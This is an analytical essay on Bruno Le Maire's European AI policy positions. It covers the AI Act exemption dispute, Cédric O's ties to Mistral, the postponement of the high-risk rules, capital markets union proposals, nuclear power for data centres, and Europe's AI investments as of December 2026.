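Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, called the choice between innovation and regulation a "false dichotomy" that technology companies had peddled for years to escape binding rules. ANSA published her statement in *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023). *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinationals, makes a similar charge and reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than 35 million euros on influencing EU technology rules in 2025.

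Le Maire could fairly have answered the word "dichotomy" by saying that he wanted innovation first and barriers afterwards, since he promised both. Nor is an argument false because companies profit from it. But the order is doubtful too. Boursorama's *Europe, Chine, États‑Unis* (2026) describes all three powers as combining regulation, innovation and industrial policy, through different institutions. China, one of the two countries Le Maire wanted to catch up with, has regulated while still innovating.

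Callamard's examples of harm were mass surveillance, policing, welfare and border control. These are all uses of AI, which the November paper would have left under the law. Her objection is therefore weaker against the paper's proposal to exempt the models than against any proposal to delay the rules on uses, such as the delay France supported two years later.

Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties made the sharper objection to exempting the models from regulation. In *Not regulating AI should be out of the question*, he imagines a healthcare provider that builds a chatbot on another company's model. If the chatbot gives patients false information, the provider may have to correct it but lacks access to the data needed to do so. Exempting the model's maker thus shifts the burden to the smaller company that uses the model. Shrishak added that an alliance representing more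 than 45,000 small and medium-sized European firms wanted a fairer division of responsibility.

The three governments had a partial answer in model cards, which were meant to pass information from developer to user. A developer can use a card to warn a healthcare provider that the model makes mistakes about medicines, but the card does not correct those mistakes. Under the November plan, a developer that left something out would have faced no penalty at first. Mensch's comparison with C has the same weakness. A programmer who uses C to create malware has to write the harmful part himself, whereas a model can write it on request. Shrishak reported that within days of Mistral's first release, in September 2023, people had shown that the model would write detailed instructions for ethnic cleansing.

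The argument about cost is stronger. *Mistral AI in Microsoft’s Orbit*, from the French foreign-policy institute IRIS, warns that such a complicated law may end up helping the large American companies, which have the resources to deal with it. But that supports putting heavier duties on the largest developers, which the three governments had opposed. O told the inquiry that the threshold was no problem for a company as rich as Mistral but would hurt small ones as powerful models became easier to train. He may be right about that, but he was wrong to say that a company crossing the threshold must ask for authorisation. The law requires it to notify the Commission and to assess and reduce the risks.

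### Cédric O and Mistral

Critics also asked whose interests the French position served. Cédric O was the minister responsible for digital affairs from March 2019 to May 2022. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral, which he advised on public affairs until February 2024. He helped launch an open letter in which 150 European companies said the AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. Corporate Europe Observatory recalls that in 2022, while still a minister, he told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation".

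In December 2023 Catherine Morin-Desailly, a centrist senator, asked how a former minister with a stake in Mistral could sit on a committee advising the government on AI. She accused him of influencing the French position, trying to weaken the Commission's draft law and being the best advocate of the American giants. Barrot, Le Maire's junior minister, replied that the government had listened to everyone and followed only the general interest, and that monitoring conflicts of interest was the job of the HATVP, the public ethics authority. He added that France had persuaded its partners that Europeans were not condemned to be "vassals" of the United States, a word Le Maire had used in the Iran dispute.

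According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the HATVP had barred O from lobbying his former colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies. Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024) reported that the authority confirmed in June 2024 that it had opened a file on him. A deputy later told the authority's president that its decisions on a former digital minister in this position might have seemed too permissive, according to a committee record of the Assemblée nationale.

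O told the inquiry in 2026 that his views had not changed "d'un iota". He said he had always supported rules for risky uses and objected only to the rules for models, which by his account negotiators added in September 2023. His defence is plausible, because he called for more regulation before ChatGPT existed. However, the Parliament had already voted for duties on such models in June 2023.

There is good evidence that Mistral had influence. Stanislas Polu, another founder who had dined with Macron, wrote of saying something one week and seeing the state announce it the next. But all of the evidence concerns access to Macron and his circle. None of it shows that O directed Le Maire, who was already calling for European champions before Mistral existed. The affair is a reason to distrust the claim that only the general interest guided France, but it is not evidence for or against regulating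 models.

### The postponement of the high-risk rules

Le Maire had left the economy ministry more than a year before France asked to delay part of the AI Act. At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin in November 2025, the digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, backed a 12-month freeze on the act's duties for high-risk systems, as CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause* reports. She said that companies needed time to adapt and protection from legal uncertainty. Germany, Sweden and Czechia also wanted a delay, while Spain and the Netherlands thought it would weaken safeguards before they took effect. France still supported some regulation. At the same summit, it joined Germany in calling for more "contestability and fairness" in the markets for cloud computing and AI, according to a French submission to the OECD.

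The governments that wanted a delay got one through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that came into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reported that month that the amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses such as screening job applicants, and the later one to AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The amendment also added a ban on apps that generate fake nude images of people.

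Le Maire's view that rules should come later has clearly gained support, but the EU has done nearly the reverse of what France, Germany and Italy asked for in their November 2023 paper. It postponed the rules on uses of AI, which the paper had accepted, while the duties on general-purpose models, which the paper had opposed, have applied since August 2025. O told the inquiry that he regretted the delay, particularly for AI products aimed at children, even though it helped his own new company, which sells educational AI to parents.

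Opinion has moved both towards and away from Le Maire's position. *L'Europe entre dans le débat sur la sécurité de l'IA* (Heine, 2026) reports that Germany rejected a pause in AI development in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development, arguing that a pause would mean falling behind. That week, Euronews asked in *L'UE peut-elle vraiment freiner l'IA malgré la promesse de von der Leyen ?* (2026) whether the EU could really slow AI down, as the Commission's president had promised.

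The delay would vindicate Le Maire only if it led to companies or models that Europe would otherwise have lacked, and a few months is too short a time to tell. Evidence on earlier regulation is also thin. Cyrielle Chatelain, who questioned O for the inquiry, said nobody had been able to give it a macroeconomic study of how the EU's data protection law had affected companies, and O had none either. She remarked that the AI Act had not stopped Mistral from growing. He answered that Mistral was older than the Act, and that the better question was whether anyone could have founded it afterwards. Neither could settle the point, but O did not think regulation was the main obstacle. He said Europe's technology companies would still be short of money even in a perfectly favourable environment.

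## How he proposed to pay for and power European AI

Le Maire had been saying for years that Europe's technology companies were short of money. In Rome in October 2023, he said that the United States had invested 50 billion euros in AI the year before, compared with 10 billion by China and 5 billion by the European Union, according to AFP's *Italy, France, Germany back 'innovation-friendly' approach to AI* (2023).

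His figures are close to those for private investment in Stanford University's AI Index, a standard source for such comparisons. For 2022 the index lists 47.4 billion dollars for the United States, 13.4 billion for China and about 11 billion for the EU and Britain together. Britain accounts for more than 4 billion of the combined figure, leaving 6 to 7 billion for the EU. At that year's exchange rate of about 0.95 euros to the dollar, Le Maire's figures were slightly too high for the United States and slightly too low for China and the EU. American investment was closer to seven times the EU's than ten times.

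The index covers money that investors put into private companies. It omits what Google or Microsoft spends on its own data centres and much of what the Chinese state spends. By the same measure, the gap has grown much wider since he spoke. In 2024 American companies attracted 109 billion dollars and French ones about 2.6 billion. In 2025 the American total was about 286 billion, compared with 12 billion for China.

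### From savings accounts to AI companies

In a speech at the opening of Google's Paris hub, *Discours de Bruno Le Maire* (2024), Le Maire called finance the first weakness of France and Europe. He said AI needed "dizaines de milliards d'euros" (tens of billions of euros), which banks could not provide alone. He argued that capital markets could provide the money if they were deep enough, so Europe urgently needed a capital markets union.

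He did not explain why banks would fall short, but the reason has as much to do with risk as with size. Banks mostly lend money they owe to their depositors. If a borrower does well, the bank gets back only its loan with interest, and if the borrower fails, the bank can lose the whole loan. A young AI company has little steady income, and its main assets are researchers who can leave and a model that may be out of date in a year. Shareholders can also lose everything they invest, but they share in any success, however large, so an investment fund can back twenty such companies and still profit if only one succeeds.

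Such funds need to raise money, but Europeans keep much of theirs in the bank. Le Maire put the total at more than 10 trillion euros, according to Agence Europe's *Capital Markets Union, France sets tone for boosting European competitiveness*. Differing national rules also make it harder to raise money across borders. Strupczewski of Reuters lists bankruptcy law, stock-market listing requirements and the taxation of capital gains among the rules that the capital markets union, launched in 2014, aims to unify. An investor in Munich who cannot tell what she would recover from a bankrupt company in Lyon will want a higher return or will invest at home.

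The argument is sound up to this point, but a single market only makes it easier for savings to move, wherever they go. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, said in February 2024 that a net 250 billion euros a year was leaving Europe, mostly for the United States. Investors who already prefer American technology might use a better European market to buy more of it. AI also competes with other investments for the money. France and Germany estimated that the green and digital transitions together needed about 500 billion euros of extra private funding every year.

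### The Ghent proposal

At a meeting of EU finance ministers in Ghent eight days after the Google speech, Le Maire proposed starting a capital markets union with as few as three or four volunteer countries. He said he had been trying to build the union for more than six years and had concluded that starting with all 27 countries was "a non-starter".

The volunteer countries would place their banks, stock exchanges and asset managers under a single EU supervisor, so that a firm working in several countries would answer to one authority. They would also create a common savings product with tax advantages for long-term investment in European businesses.

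The third element was a guarantee for *securitisation*, in which a bank turns loans into securities and sells them. A bank that has made a thousand car loans, for example, can sell investors the right to the repayments. It gets its cash back at once, passes on some or all of the risk, and can lend again. A guarantor would cover part of the losses if borrowers defaulted, making cautious investors more willing to buy. Le Maire did not say who the guarantor would be. Securitisation has had a poor reputation since American banks used it to sell on unsound mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. Its connection with AI is also indirect, because banks mostly bundle ordinary loans and would mostly use the money to make more of them. The savings product would have done more for AI companies if savers' money went into shares.

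Bloomberg's *French Finance Minister Le Maire Stirs Discord With Two-Speed Pitch* (2024) reported that his colleagues were divided. Christian Lindner, Germany's finance minister, wanted "a top-speed CMU with all 27" instead of a multi-speed one. He did not rule out smaller groups, but indicated that Germany would not join this one. Paolo Gentiloni, the EU's economy commissioner, welcomed the initiative but defended the effort to get everyone to agree. Paschal Donohoe, who chaired the euro-area finance ministers, promised to talk to Le Maire, who had dismissed the joint statement Donohoe was drafting as containing "nothing or almost nothing". The Danish minister, Stephanie Lose, was the most sympathetic and thought countries should be able to go ahead where there was no reason not to.

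Lindner had the stronger argument on size. The union is meant to create a large pool of money, and three or four countries without Germany would have made a small one. Le Maire had a precedent in the Schengen system of open borders, which five countries began in 1985 and most of Europe later joined, but West Germany was one of the five. When Le Maire returned to the idea in September 2025, he told Rose and Loeve that Germany, France and Italy should go first.

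Since then the EU has mostly followed Lindner's route. In March 2025 the European Commission widened the project and renamed it the "savings and investments union", a strategy that radical centre's *What is the savings and investments union?* (2026) summarises. On 9 October 2026 finance ministers agreed the main points of their position on its central package of laws. Under this position, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) would take over supervision of the most significant cross-border trading venues from national regulators. It would also supervise the big institutions that settle trades and hold securities, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026). Simon Harris, the Irish finance minister, called the agreement the "biggest move in decades", according to The Irish Times' *EU governments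 agree on long-stalled capital markets reform* (2026).

The package is not yet law because the European Parliament still has to settle its own position and then negotiate with the governments. Securitisation has moved faster. The Parliament and the governments reached a political agreement on new rules that same month, as the European Commission announced in *The Commission welcomes the political agreement* (2026).

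Of Le Maire's proposals, the savings product has come closest to being carried out by the coalition of volunteers he wanted. In June 2025 seven countries, including France, Germany and Spain, launched a shared label for savings products that invest mainly in Europe. Spain created an account, Financia Europa, in October 2026. Neither is yet the single product he wanted. He was wrong that nothing could start with all 27 EU countries, but two and a half years after Ghent his impatience looks reasonable.

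### The nuclear argument

In his speech at Google's hub, Le Maire also said that France, unlike some of its European competitors, could produce a gigawatt of low-carbon power "sans difficulté" (without difficulty) because it believed in nuclear energy. He said a large data centre would need the equivalent of one reactor's power, or almost enough for a city of 500,000 people. He wished good luck to the countries that had given up nuclear power. Germany had closed its last reactors ten months earlier.

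The comparison with a reactor is fair, since French reactors have capacities of 0.9 to 1.6 gigawatts. Few data centres came near a gigawatt when he spoke, but developers now build them on that scale.

At France's average rate of use, a city of 500,000 draws about 370 megawatts, little more than a third of a gigawatt, so the comparison with a city does not hold. France uses about 450 terawatt-hours of electricity a year across its homes, factories, offices and trains, and has about 69 million people. That is some 6,500 kilowatt-hours per person, or an average draw of about 0.74 kilowatts. Even on a cold winter evening, when national demand can approach 90 gigawatts, the city's share would be about 650 megawatts.

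A data centre that drew a full gigawatt all year would use as much electricity as 1.3 million people in France. Homes take about a third of French electricity, so counting only household use raises the figure to about four million. Le Maire's comparison would work only if each inhabitant of his city used about 17,500 kilowatt-hours a year, well above even the American average.

His mistake made the data centre seem to need less power than it does. Correcting it strengthens his claim that AI needs a great deal of power, but makes "without difficulty" harder to accept. France does have electricity to spare for now. In 2024 it exported about 90 terawatt-hours more than it imported, enough for ten data centres of this size. The six new reactors he promised matter less, because the government has since delayed the first from 2035 to 2038. Nuclear power is also not the only steady source of low-carbon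 electricity, since Norway has no nuclear plants and gets nearly all its power from dams.

Cheap, clean power also does little by itself to bring about the independence he wanted. It influences where companies build data centres, but American companies can buy French electricity as easily as French ones can. Microsoft's investment of 4 billion euros, which Le Maire welcomed three months after the speech, went partly into data centres in France that Microsoft controls.

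### The ASML interview

In September 2025, when Rose and Loeve asked Le Maire about ASML's 1.3 billion euro investment in Mistral, he was already a paid adviser to ASML. He said the investment could start more consolidation in Europe's fragmented technology industry. "Our ambition is to unite players from this ecosystem," he told them, so that European technology could rival that of America and China. He did not make clear whether "our" meant Europe's ambition or ASML's.

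He was praising an investment by ASML, a company that paid him, and the investment has done well. Investors valued Mistral at 11.7 billion euros in September 2025, and by the following June it was in funding talks at a valuation of about 20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Mistral is in funding talks at a €20bn valuation*). In September 2026 it raised 3 billion euros at a valuation of more than 21 billion. Subtracting the new money leaves more than 18 billion, so ASML's original stake had gained roughly half in value, on paper, within a year.

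Samsung, the South Korean electronics company, led Mistral's new funding round, with the Commission-backed Scaleup Europe Fund as co-leader, according to *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026). A South Korean investor does not expose Mistral to orders from Washington, but the round did not bring the consolidation of European companies that Le Maire had hoped for.

In the interview, Le Maire also called the Commission too passive in the face of American and Chinese competition, and said its "technocrats" did not understand the need for "massive, fast and efficient decisions". The charge of passivity is harder to sustain now that a Commission-backed fund has helped to finance Europe's best-known AI company. His complaint about speed still has support. González (2026) reported in *Europa reivindica su papel en la inteligencia artificial* that large companies at a Paris summit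 in December 2026 were again asking for quicker procedures and more money for infrastructure.

Le Maire also said that American technology companies were overvalued and that the bubble was likely to burst "in the coming months", which could set off a recession. It had not burst by December 2026, more than fourteen months later. ASML's share price and sales show how strong demand has been, because chipmakers order its machines only when they expect to sell many more chips. Its shares had risen 60 per cent in 2026 by July, according to Clubic's *Le gros boom d'ASML* (2026). Euronews' *ASML affiche un chiffre d'affaires record de 11,7 milliards €* (2026) reported that the company announced record sales of 11.7 billion euros in October.

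He was wrong about the timing, though American companies may still be overvalued. In his favour, the forecast did not serve his client, which would lose orders in a crash. But it fits badly with the rest of the interview. When Rose and Loeve asked him about the gap in value between Mistral and companies such as OpenAI, he answered that Europe needed a bigger pool of capital. If American valuations are a bubble, Europe should not try to close all of that gap. Mistral's valuation has also climbed during the boom, and a crash in America would probably make it harder for European companies to raise money too.

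### European AI in December 2026

Mistral's 3 billion euro round was the largest equity round a European technology company had ever raised, according to Stanciuc. It was well below the tens of billions that Le Maire said AI required, and about one per cent of what private investors put into American AI companies in 2025. Investors valued Mistral at 21 billion euros, while a year earlier they had already valued OpenAI at hundreds of billions of dollars.

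On 6 October 2026 Mistral presented its newest model, Le Chonk, in a field that RTL's *Mistral face aux géants américains de l'IA* (2026) described as dominated by the United States and China. In *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, Mistral says it aims to make models with downloadable weights as good as the best models. That would reduce the dependence Le Maire feared. Mistral gives Europe a supplier of its own, but the strongest models with downloadable weights are still Chinese, and the strongest models overall are American.

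European governments and companies tried to add to this in Paris at the start of December. Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens promised to work together on AI projects, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. Mistral and ASML will develop computing capacity in Europe. ASML, Airbus, BMW and Siemens will set up large centres to design chips for cars, aircraft and robots. Mistral will also build models with BMW and Siemens for designing and testing vehicles, and work with Airbus on a lower-emission aircraft.

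The plan is closer to the "Airbus of AI" that Le Maire proposed in 2019 than to the "European OpenAI" he called for in 2023. It relies on established manufacturers, and most of the projects apply AI to things Europe already makes well. The French presidency estimated that they could add up to 150 billion euros a year to European output by 2030–2035. That upper limit would be a little under one per cent of the EU's economy, and the estimate comes from one of the governments promoting the plan. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than 3 billion euros in total.

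Seven countries, including France, Germany and Italy, also launched a non-profit laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative, for research that would pay off too slowly for private investors. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) puts its initial funding at more than 1 billion euros. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD, have committed 800 million of that over five years. Le Maire had wanted a similar coalition of willing states for capital markets, but Germany was not part of that earlier effort.

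The participating countries also plan to give the laboratory 100 million hours of GPU time a year. That equals about 11,400 chips running day and night, whereas the largest American data centres hold hundreds of thousands. The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.
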